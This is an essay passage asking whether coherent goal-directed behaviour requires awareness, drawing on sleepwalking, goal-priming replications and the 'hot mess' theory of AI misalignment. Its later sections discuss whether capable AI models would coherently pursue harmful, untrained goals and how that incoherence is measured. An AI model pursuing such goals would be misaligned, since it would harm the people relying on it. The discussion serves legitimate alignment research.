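When one method is blocked, the headless frog can use another, such as wiping with the other foot or rubbing against a surface. It can also reach a leg in an unusual position. This behaviour is more flexible than sweating or shivering, but nothing suggests that the frog can invent a new method.

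The wiping movements do not hinder the removal of the acid. In Lewes's divided frog, however, the hind legs made crawling movements while the front legs lay still, so the animal stayed in place.

None of these experiments changed the value of clean skin to the frog in the way that outcome devaluation changes the value of food to a rat. The response weakens with repetition, so the 2024 experiment left at least two minutes between stimuli. But this weakening depends on how often the stimulus occurs, not on whether the frog still wants the result. Lewes called the wiping voluntary because the frog used different means, but that is not enough to make it goal-directed under the definition used here.

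The comparison with spinal injuries in people suggests that the headless frog is not aware of the acid or the wiping. Nobody has proved this, and the frog's behaviour cannot settle it.

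## Sleepwalking and goal priming

A defender of the reply can dismiss shivering and the headless frog's wiping as involuntary more easily than sleepwalking and goal priming, because the latter involve movements that people normally control. Some sleepwalkers get out of bed, make a meal and go back to sleep without remembering any of it. In priming experiments, psychologists have claimed that a few words in a puzzle can make people try harder. A sleepwalker may be unaware of the behaviour itself, while a volunteer in a priming experiment knows what she is doing but supposedly not what gave her the goal.

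### What sleepwalkers do and what they report

*Somnambulism: Diagnosis and treatment* describes an eight-year-old boy who got up between midnight and 3 am. He used the toilet, recited bits of conversation or acted out a scene from a television serial. His eyes were open, but he did not respond to his name. After five to seven minutes he went back to bed, and remembered nothing when he woke. Adults can do more elaborate things. *Sleep Deprivation Reveals Altered Brain Perfusion Patterns in Somnambulism* mentions sleepwalkers who prepare food or get ready for work in the middle of the night, and estimates that 2 to 4 per cent of adults sleepwalk.

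Sleepwalking begins when someone wakes only partly from non-REM sleep, usually its deepest stage. Researchers discovered this in the 1960s, when they thought deep sleep was largely dreamless, and many concluded that sleepwalkers were unconscious. In later studies, 66 to 94 per cent of adult patients remembered an experience from at least one episode in their lives. These figures do not measure how often episodes involve an experience, since a patient who has had hundreds of episodes is counted after remembering an experience from just one.

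Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, recorded the brain activity of 22 adults who had sleepwalking or related conditions and questioned them straight after episodes. They recorded first overnight and then during the day after 25 hours without sleep, when they also played increasingly loud sounds to provoke episodes. Three experts agreed on 75 episodes, and the experimenters managed to interview the patient after 57 of them. After 56 per cent of these 57 episodes, patients described an experience. After 25 per cent, they said they had experienced something but could not recall what, and after 19 per cent they reported no experience.

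The experiences often involved danger. One patient needed to save ladybirds from dying, and another had to find her baby daughter, who had fallen off the bed. In 15 of the 32 episodes with a described experience, the patient's behaviour clearly matched the description.

The 11 episodes without reported experience matter most for the objection. Patients talked in nine of them and looked frightened in four. One man said he had only turned over in bed, when he had sat up with a frightened expression. But these episodes lasted 19 seconds on average, compared with 37 seconds for episodes in which behaviour matched an experience. Complex behaviour, such as searching under the bed, occurred in the longer episodes and tended to accompany reports of experience. So the more a patient seemed to be pursuing a goal, the more likely the patient was to be conscious of something.

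No patient in this study left the bed, so it is weak evidence about people who cook or drive. Patients who reported no experience may have had one and forgotten it within seconds, but the recordings make that less likely as a general explanation. Before patients moved, the back of the brain showed less slow, sleep-like activity if they later reported an experience, even if they could not recall its content. The same difference separates dreaming from dreamless sleep. But the study's comparison depends on only 11 episodes without reported experience, from seven people.

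### A brain that is partly awake

*Violent and Complex Behaviors and Non-Restorative Sleep Are the Main Features* describes a scan of blood flow during a sleepwalking episode. Part of the cingulate cortex, deep in the middle of the brain, and part of the cerebellum were active, while large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex were not. Doctors have also recorded a few episodes by chance in patients who had electrodes inside their brains. In these recordings, areas involved in movement and emotion were active, while the frontal and parietal areas and the hippocampus, which helps form memories, still showed signs of sleep.

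Scalp recordings are less consistent. *Brain localization and morphological changes in NREM parasomnias*, a systematic review, reports that their findings sometimes contradict one another and point to different brain regions.

Bach said that people without a conductor would be like sleepwalkers. Sleepwalkers' frontal areas are asleep, which fits the comparison, since an early version of his theory placed the conductor in the prefrontal cortex. But most of the patients Cataldi and colleagues interviewed had experienced something. Sleepwalkers may therefore lack planning and reflection but still have experiences, which would make them a poor model of a person without consciousness. If their behaviour is incoherent, the sleeping frontal cortex could be the reason, whether or not they have experiences.

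### The trial of Kenneth Parks

On 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove about 20 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home in Ontario. He killed his mother-in-law, seriously injured his father-in-law, and then drove to a police station to report what he had done. By his account, he got on very well with both of them. The expert witnesses agreed that he had been sleepwalking. He was acquitted, and in 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R v Parks*.

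Spitz and Grant (1993) explain in *R. v. Parks* that the court had to decide whether Parks's acts were simply involuntary, which would entitle him to go free, or made involuntary by a disease of the mind, which would leave insanity as his only defence. They criticise the judgments for not properly clarifying how to tell these apart, but the acts were involuntary either way.

Canadian judges had already described automatism, the legal term for such a state, as unconscious and involuntary behaviour by someone who is able to act but does not know what he is doing. Behaviour can fit this description even if it appears to have a goal, as driving to a particular house does. The defence is not limited to sleep. In *R. v. Sullivan*, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, two men argued that drugs had put them in a state of automatism when they became violent.

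*Unconscious Motives and Actions*, by the philosopher Lumer (2019), gives a reason for treating awareness as essential to responsibility. The threat of punishment can deter people only if they recognise what they are about to do and connect it with the punishment. This gives courts a good reason to care about awareness, but if the legal test for a voluntary act already includes consciousness, a defender of the reply cannot use the verdict as evidence.

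Under the definition used here, the attack was voluntary if Parks could have started, withheld or altered it according to what he wanted. If he was as fond of his parents-in-law as he said, he had strong reason to stop, but he did not. This suggests that the attack was involuntary, whether or not he was aware of it. It is weaker evidence than an experiment would be, because nobody knows what he wanted during the episode.

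### Obstacles and injuries

Sleepwalkers can adjust their movements. The boy who walked to the toilet had to find the door, and a sleepwalker who drives has to keep correcting the steering, but both are well-practised skills. Lumer thinks that even complex sleepwalking consists mostly of automatic responses to the surroundings, with some primitive decisions that start new sequences of action. To test flexibility properly, an experimenter would have to block a sleepwalker's usual route and see whether he found an unfamiliar one.

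There is better evidence that sleepwalking can undermine a person's goals. *Somnambulism: Emergency Department Admissions* describes people who wake up to find overturned furniture, scratches and wounds, though it also mentions the common belief that sleepwalkers are protected from hurting themselves. *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias* (2026) notes that sleepwalkers are less sensitive to pain, so they may miss a warning that would stop someone awake.

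Suppose a sleepwalker climbs out of an upstairs window to escape a fire she is dreaming about. This serves her goal as she understands the situation, but it puts her in danger for no reason. Similarly, people dying of cold may undress because they feel hot. In both cases the person may be conscious but badly mistaken.

Lumer calls sleepwalking an action only in a broad sense, because the sleepwalker does not weigh the act against the other things she values. Someone awake who thinks of going outside may remember that it is snowing, that she has no shoes on and that her children are asleep upstairs. Lumer attributes this to a conscious thought becoming available to many parts of the brain at once, any of which can supply a reason not to act. This supports the looser claim that consciousness makes behaviour more coherent. But the patients who were rescuing ladybirds were conscious too, and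 no such reason stopped them. If Lumer is right about how these reasons arise, having an experience is not enough to produce them.

Sleepwalking is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that coherent voluntary behaviour needs awareness. The episodes with the best evidence of unawareness are short and have little obvious purpose, and sleepwalkers often have experiences during the more purposeful ones. The boy's trip to the toilet is a more promising counterexample, since it achieved something useful and he never hurt himself, but his lack of memory afterwards does not show that he was unaware at the time.

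### Word puzzles that set a goal

Goal-priming experiments avoid many of these problems because the volunteers are awake. Priming means influencing how people respond by first exposing them to a word, picture or other stimulus. Some kinds are well established. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Lee-Chai and colleagues (2001) made the bolder claim that a stimulus can activate a goal without the person's awareness and that the goal can then guide behaviour.

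In their first experiment, 78 participants began by finding 13 words in a grid of letters. For one group, seven of the words concerned achievement, such as "win", "strive" and "succeed". The other group looked for neutral words such as "carpet" and "river". Everyone then had ten minutes to find as many hidden words as possible in three new puzzles about food, insects and colours. According to Lumer's summary, the achievement group found 26 words on average and the neutral group found 21.5. No participant suspected that the first puzzle had affected the later ones.

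Bargh and colleagues also tested whether priming had activated a goal or just a passing association. In another experiment, some participants spent five minutes drawing their family tree between the first puzzle and the test. The effect more than doubled after this delay, although a simple association should fade over time. In further experiments, primed participants were more likely to keep working after a signal to stop and to return to a task after an interruption, as people do when they are deliberately trying to do well.

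Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Hans Marien tested effort more directly in 2008. Students squeezed a handgrip when a signal appeared. Before this, the experimenters showed some of them words about exertion, flashed too briefly to read consciously. For one group, they paired these words with visible positive words, such as "good". Students shown the exertion words started squeezing sooner than the others, but only the group shown the paired words also squeezed harder. Aarts and colleagues concluded that the hidden words prepared the action and the positive words made it seem worth more effort.

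If these results are right, people can put more effort into something because of a value they did not notice acquiring. That is close to wanting something without being aware of it, which the objector's argument requires.

### Failed replications

Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated two of the word-puzzle experiments in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013). Bargh no longer had the original puzzles, so the team made new ones with the same achievement words. They used five versions of each priming puzzle, in case one arrangement gave better practice for the test. Participants drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter did not know which group they were in.

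| Experiment | Words found after achievement words | Words found after neutral words | Participants analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargh and colleagues, no delay | 26 | 21.5 | 78 tested |
| Harris and colleagues, no delay | 17.8 | 19.4 | 98 |
| Harris and colleagues, five-minute delay | 19.3 | 19.3 | 66 |

Psychologists often express such differences as d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Harris and colleagues estimate that d was 0.70 in the original experiment without a delay. If the true effect were that large, their own two experiments would have had 93 and 80 per cent chances of detecting it. If it were only 0.20, each would have had less than a 20 per cent chance, so the two experiments cannot rule out a small effect.

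Bargh suggested that the experimenter leaving the room might have mattered. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers had reported priming effects in online studies, where no experimenter is present.

### What the meta-analyses can show

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are more favourable to priming. In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues summarise their 2016 meta-analysis of 133 studies in which people came across words connected with an action or a goal. The average effect was about 0.35, and it was stronger for goals that people valued more. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, analysed 351 studies and found a similar average of 0.37. They also report that lowering the value of a behaviour weakened the effect when the prime was about behaviour, such as the word "go", but not when it was about something else, such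 as a church.

This last finding resembles outcome devaluation in rats, and we would expect it if some primes work through goals. But that conclusion depends on whether the underlying studies are reliable.

In a goal-priming study with 39 people in each group, chance makes the measured effect size (d) vary by about √(2/39), or 0.23. A result must be roughly twice that, or 0.45, to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.20 and journals publish only significant results in the expected direction, every published study of this size will report an effect more than twice as large as the real one. If there is no effect, about one in 40 studies conducted will seem to confirm it. Averaging the published studies does not correct this error, because the average leaves out the unpublished results.

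Weingarten and colleagues found only a little publication bias, and Dai and colleagues report that their result held after several corrections for it. But Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) argues that small studies, flexible analysis and selective publication only made the effect look robust. Researchers have a similar disagreement about priming in the workplace. *An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* (2023) found an average effect of 0.44 for achievement goals, while *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (2021) mainly criticises the field studies for those two problems.

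Direct replications avoid much of this problem if researchers publish them whatever the result. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* collected 70 close replications of priming experiments. None of the 52 by independent teams found a significant effect in the original direction, and their average effect was almost exactly zero. Twelve of the 18 that involved an original author found a significant effect in that direction. Original authors may know details of the method that others miss, or they may be more likely to get the result they expect. The large effects in the early experiments therefore deserve little confidence, although the collection covers many kinds of priming and does not prove that every goal-priming effect is false.

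### What the volunteers were unaware of

Even a reliable priming effect would not show that people were unaware of its cause. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that many tests of awareness are too weak. In their view, a good test must be reliable, cover the information that influenced the behaviour, take place as soon as possible, and be sensitive enough to detect what a person knows. Priming researchers often wait until the end of the session to ask participants whether one task affected another. A participant might have noticed all the words about winning, tried harder because of them, and then forgotten this or thought it not worth mentioning. In the first experiment by Harris and colleagues, three of the 106 participants worked out the hypothesis, so it was possible to notice the connection.

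The words in the handgrip experiment were flashed, which made their influence harder for people to notice. But in that experiment, as in the word puzzles, participants knew what they were doing and why, because the experimenter had told them to squeeze the grip or to find as many words as they could. At most, a prime made them pursue a conscious goal with more energy. Lumer argues that priming usually works by influencing a conscious decision, for instance by making an effective search strategy come to mind first.

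By analogy, a hungry shopper might buy more food than usual because the supermarket smells of fresh bread. She may be unaware of that cause, but she knows that she is shopping, so the trip is not an example of coherent behaviour without awareness.

So goal priming is also weak evidence against the claim that coherent voluntary behaviour needs awareness. The effects may not be real, and if they are, they refute only the much stronger claim, which few defenders need to make, that people must be aware of everything that influences their goals.

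### The selfish goal

Julie Huang and John Bargh draw a broader conclusion from this research in *The Selfish Goal* (2014). They compare goals with genes, which can spread through effects that do not benefit the organism carrying them. They propose that an active goal, conscious or not, directs a person's attention, judgements and behaviour towards achieving it, even at the expense of the person's other interests. Once the goal is achieved, it loses its influence and another takes over.

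Suppose a man is saving for a house. On Monday he compares mortgages and cancels a magazine subscription. On Friday he wants to impress his new colleagues, so he books an expensive restaurant and pays for everyone. Each day's behaviour serves that day's goal well, but on Friday he spends what he saved on Monday. On Huang and Bargh's account, his behaviour is consistent when judged by each goal separately, even though he is not consistent as a person.

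The proposal matters because coherence, as defined here, requires one agent to have consistent goals. If we treat each goal as an agent, the man's behaviour is coherent on both days, but only because the conflict is now between agents. Almost any behaviour would count as coherent on that basis. If we treat the man as the agent, he has undermined himself, unless impressing his colleagues was worth the delay to him.

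Calling a goal "selfish" is a metaphor, and critics can object that only people act, not goals. The psychiatrist George Ainslie raised a different objection in a commentary on the article, arguing that goals have to compete for a common currency of reward. This is similar to Cabanac's suggestion that pleasure lets an animal weigh warmth against food. On this view, the man's goals are not independent, because the restaurant and the house both have to be worth something to him. His inconsistency could come from giving too much weight to a reward close at hand.

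Another problem is that Huang and Bargh rely heavily on priming experiments, which have a weak replication record. This does not refute the whole proposal, because people with several goals plainly do undermine their own efforts. But a theory that explains inconsistency also has to explain how so many people act consistently enough to reach long-term goals, such as saving for a house.

The proposal does not clearly help either side in the dispute about consciousness. If unconscious goals control behaviour in turn, each independently of the others, they do not produce coherence across a person's life, which supports the reply. But Huang and Bargh think conscious goals work in much the same way. If they are right, becoming aware of a goal would not by itself reconcile it with the others.

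### Sleepwalking, priming and the five questions

| Question | Sleepwalking | Goal priming |
|---|---|---|
| Does it restore a target after a disturbance? | It can, as when a sleepwalker steers round furniture | Reportedly, since primed people returned to an interrupted task |
| Can it use other means when one is blocked? | Perhaps, but the evidence is mostly about familiar routes and skills | Yes, but people searching for words can do this without a prime |
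| Do its parts work against its end? | They may serve a dreamed goal while endangering the sleeper | Not in these experiments, though an active goal could conflict with others |
| Can it be withheld or changed when the result is no longer wanted? | Apparently not according to the person's waking wants | The task can; whether the prime's influence can is uncertain |
| Is there awareness, and of what? | Often of a dreamlike situation, sometimes apparently of nothing | Of the task and its goal, but supposedly not of the prime's influence |

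One of Lumer's examples may be more useful to the objector than either of these cases. A teacher absorbed in his lecture walks across the room and opens a window without noticing. He is awake, and the movement has a purpose separate from the lecture. An experimenter could test whether it is voluntary by giving him a reason to keep the window shut, such as noisy building work outside, and seeing whether he does. It would be hard to rule out that he had noticed the noise and briefly thought about the window. Lumer points out that people usually do such things alongside conscious activities and keep some watch over them, so they can stop if something goes wrong.

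## A survey that ranked animals, people and machines by coherence

No instrument measures how coherently an animal, person or machine behaves. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google Brain, asked people to judge it and published the results in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He wanted to test an assumption behind a common argument about the dangers of AI, that a very intelligent machine would pursue one goal with great consistency. His wording is relevant to the dispute about the sleeper because, like the reply, it refers to consistent goals and self-undermining behaviour.

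### How the survey worked

One person listed machine-learning models, a second listed non-human organisms, a third listed well-known people, and a fourth listed institutions such as companies and governments. Five people then ranked all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also ranked the entities by intelligence, so 14 people took part in total.

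The coherence raters answered a single question, which Sohl-Dickstein phrased in three ways in the hope of making it less ambiguous:

1. How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimise "a single fixed utility function"?
2. How well does its behaviour fit a coherent and consistent set of goals?
3. How far is it from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the entity prefers.

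The intelligence raters had to judge an entity's abilities and ignore how well it uses them. A brilliant student who never finishes an essay should therefore rank high for intelligence, even if she ranks low for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein suspected that more intelligent things are less coherent, but he did not tell the raters this. Each rater saw the list in a random order and ranked it by either intelligence or coherence, so nobody could adjust one ranking to fit the other. The raters were scientists he knew, all with a PhD or working towards one, and he describes the survey as a pilot.

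### More intelligent, less coherent

The results matched his suspicion. Among living creatures, institutions and machine-learning models alike, the entities that one group of raters considered more intelligent tended to be those the other group considered less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the correlation as strong for living creatures and machine-learning models and moderate for institutions.

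The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein reports that the trend is larger than the statistical uncertainty, but warns that the disagreement casts doubt on what the coherence question measured. Averaging does not remove this problem, because if three raters rank entities by how simple their goals are and three by how little their parts conflict, the average measures neither property.

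The trend among institutions could also have come from how people choose examples. Suppose an organisation becomes well known if it is either very clever or very well organised, and those that are neither go bankrupt. Every badly organised institution on a list of well-known ones would then have to be clever, even if the two properties were unrelated among institutions as a whole.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests another explanation himself. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people understand fewer of the crow's actions. Someone who sees a crow drop a walnut on a road may think the bird is clumsy until a car cracks the shell.

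If the rankings are right, they seem to count against the idea that consciousness makes behaviour coherent, because people ranked among the least coherent living creatures. But people have far more goals and abilities to organise than sea anemones do, and might be even less coherent without consciousness. Testing that would require comparing people with equally capable creatures that lack consciousness.

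In the survey, machine-learning models ranked well below living creatures for coherence, even when raters judged them equally intelligent. Someone who thinks that animals are conscious and machines are not could attribute the difference to consciousness. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution explains it instead, since extra intelligence lasts only if animals use it in ways that help them survive and reproduce. Comparisons between such different things are also shaky. At least one rater ranked every institution as more intelligent than every individual person because institutions consist of people.

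### Why simple regulators do well

The essay's diagram of intelligence and coherence reportedly has a thermostat in the corner for things that are coherent but unintelligent. The raters did not rank thermostats, since none of the four lists covered household devices, but the wording of the question favours rating them as coherent. A simple utility function, −(T − 20)², where T is the room temperature in °C, describes a thermostat set to 20 °C quite well. It is highest at 20 °C and falls as the room gets warmer or colder.

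Some readers objected that simple systems look coherent only in a narrow range of settings. We usually picture a thermostat on a living-room wall, where it works, but with a lit match beside it, it would leave the heating off while the room froze. Army ants follow one another's scent trails, which normally keeps the column together, but if the column loops back on itself, the ants can march in a circle until they die. Crows and people live in more varied surroundings, so an observer sees more of their failures.

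This objection shows that a high rating partly reflects how well the surroundings suit the entity. It does not show that the thermostat is a hot mess, because even beside the match its parts do not conflict, and it keeps doing one thing, although that thing is now useless. The brainless frog that sits still in slowly heated water is limited in a similar way.

Simple systems also have fewer ways to be incoherent. Something with n possible actions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of actions that could conflict. A heating system that can only run a boiler and a fan has one such pair, while a person with 100 possible actions has 4,950. If only 1 per cent of her pairs conflict, she still has about 50 conflicts and will look much less coherent than the heating system.

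A third objection compares a person who heats a room with the window open on a cold day to a thermostat that keeps the boiler on in the same room. Both waste the same amount of heat, but only the person seems incoherent. Under the definition used in the reply, the difference is that she presumably also wants a low heating bill and could close the window. The thermostat has no second goal and cannot close the window, so it avoids undermining itself only because it can do so little.

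The sleeper's temperature control deserves more credit than that. Her body can both produce and shed heat, and it needs to save water and energy as well as stay warm, so it could work against itself in many ways, but it mostly doesn't.

### Three questions with different answers

The three phrasings of the coherence question differ in meaning. Suppose a lawyer winds up her cases properly, saves enough for a farm, and gives up her practice at 50 to keep sheep. She is now good at lambing. Her goals have changed, so a single fixed utility function fits her life badly, but she has not undermined herself. Now suppose a man starts the same diet every January and abandons it every February. His goal is simple and never changes, but he keeps defeating it. A rater who concentrates on the first phrasing may rank the man higher, while one who concentrates on the third should rank the lawyer higher.

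The phrasings also give different answers about fever. If the sleeper's body maximises −(T − 37)², then 37 °C scores 0 and 38.5 °C scores −2.25. Yet during an infection her body keeps its temperature near 38.5 °C, which has the lower score. A function with a different target for infected bodies would fit, but using one again risks choosing the goal after seeing the outcome. The third phrasing gives a clearer answer, because the body's responses in a fever do not work against each other.

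Sohl-Dickstein would like to replace opinions with measurements. For living things, he proposes finding a resource that limits them, such as food or time, and measuring what share of it they use for activities not directly linked to survival or reproduction. A larger share would mean a less coherent creature. None of the energy a mouse uses to keep warm would count against its coherence, because keeping warm is directly linked to survival.

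But this measure could miss the clearest way a system can undermine itself. If a body shivered and sweated at once, an experimenter who counted both as serving survival would record no incoherence. The experimenter would also have to decide whether play helps a young animal survive, and Sohl-Dickstein says such questions have no clear answer.

### Measuring the errors instead

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested AI models with a measure that needs no raters. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers, and the idea goes back to a footnote in his essay. They give a model the same task many times and compare the results with a target, such as the correct answer. Bias is the distance between the average result and the target. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual results from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

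error = bias² + variance

The researchers call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a heater should keep a room at 20 °C but always keeps it at 25 °C. Its bias is 5 degrees and its variance is 0, so its error is 25 and its error-incoherence is 0/25, or 0. A second heater produces 15 °C on half the days and 25 °C on the other half. Its average is correct, so its bias is 0, but every result is 5 degrees from that average. Its variance and error are therefore both 25, and its error-incoherence is 25/25, or 1. The two heaters are equally inaccurate, but turning the dial down 5 degrees would correct the first, while no fixed adjustment would correct the second.

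A third heater produces 20 °C on half of all days and 22 °C on the rest. Its average is 21 °C, so its squared bias is 1, its variance is 1 and its error is 2. This is less than a tenth of the first heater's error, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 instead of 0. The measure describes the kind of errors a system makes, regardless of their size. A perfect heater has no error-incoherence value, because 0/0 is undefined.

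### Results for AI models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models were available in the summer of 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, questions about safety, and 500 programming problems. Each model attempted each task at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

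Their most consistent result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each science question into a longer and a shorter half. Errors were clearly more incoherent in the longer half, although both halves were correct about as often. The same was true of programming attempts with more actions.

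Model size had a less consistent effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. The survey's pattern of more intelligence going with less coherence therefore held only in some conditions.

They also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models ended up closer to the bottom. But their bias (consistent error) shrank faster than their variance (inconsistent error), so a larger share of the remaining error was incoherent.

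Averaging several answers reduces this kind of error. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same. If one answer has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 4/5, or 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging is harder with actions, because an action already taken, such as boarding the wrong train, can't be averaged with better ones.

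### The same mistake every time

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that, on this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent, and so does a rock. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model, but said that a rock has no value on the measure until somebody specifies a target for it and a way to compare its behaviour with that target.

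The critic also describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is almost 1. The critic asks why this should reassure anyone that the model will not coherently pursue harmful goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would be much better than one with consistent errors, because any goal it pursued without being trained to would probably change from one occasion to the next.

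The reply is reasonable if the question is whether errors follow a pattern, but errors that follow a pattern can also be self-undermining. A dieter who skips lunch and then overeats at dinner may end each day exactly 500 calories over his limit. His error-incoherence is 0, although he defeats his own purpose. The measure was meant for AI models with a known target, and it cannot replace the definition of coherence in the reply.

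Body temperature shows how far the two can come apart. The following calculations use a target of 37 °C and simplify each case to one steady temperature or two equally common ones:

| Case | Temperature (°C) | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy person over a day | 36.3 and 37.3 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Patient under general anaesthesia | Steady at 34.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0 |
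| Person with a fever | Steady at 38.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel in the desert | 34.2 and 41 | 0.36 | 11.56 | 0.97 |

The anaesthetised patient has by far the worst temperature control of the three people, but her error-incoherence is 0 because she is cold all the time. The healthy person scores 0.86 because her small error comes mostly from a normal daily rhythm. The camel scores worst, although its temperature swings are useful to it. A target that followed each animal's normal rhythm would remove most of these errors, but it would have to come from outside the formula.

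### What follows for temperature control

By the survey's wording, a sleeping person's ordinary temperature control should rank high for coherence. A simple utility function describes it fairly well, it fits a consistent set of goals, and its parts rarely work against each other. The parts also work together well in a fever, but a simple utility function describes fever less well. The objections to giving thermostats a high rating weaken this result only a little, because the body has more goals to balance than a thermostat and more ways to fail.

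Error-incoherence gives no general verdict on temperature control, since the answer changes with the target.

None of these definitions includes awareness or voluntary control. A rater could rank the sleeper's temperature control without knowing whether she was awake, and the variance of her temperature is the same whether or not she notices it. A defender who adopts the survey's wording must therefore accept that the sleeper's temperature control is coherent. The defender needs a separate reason for the reply's restriction to voluntary behaviour.
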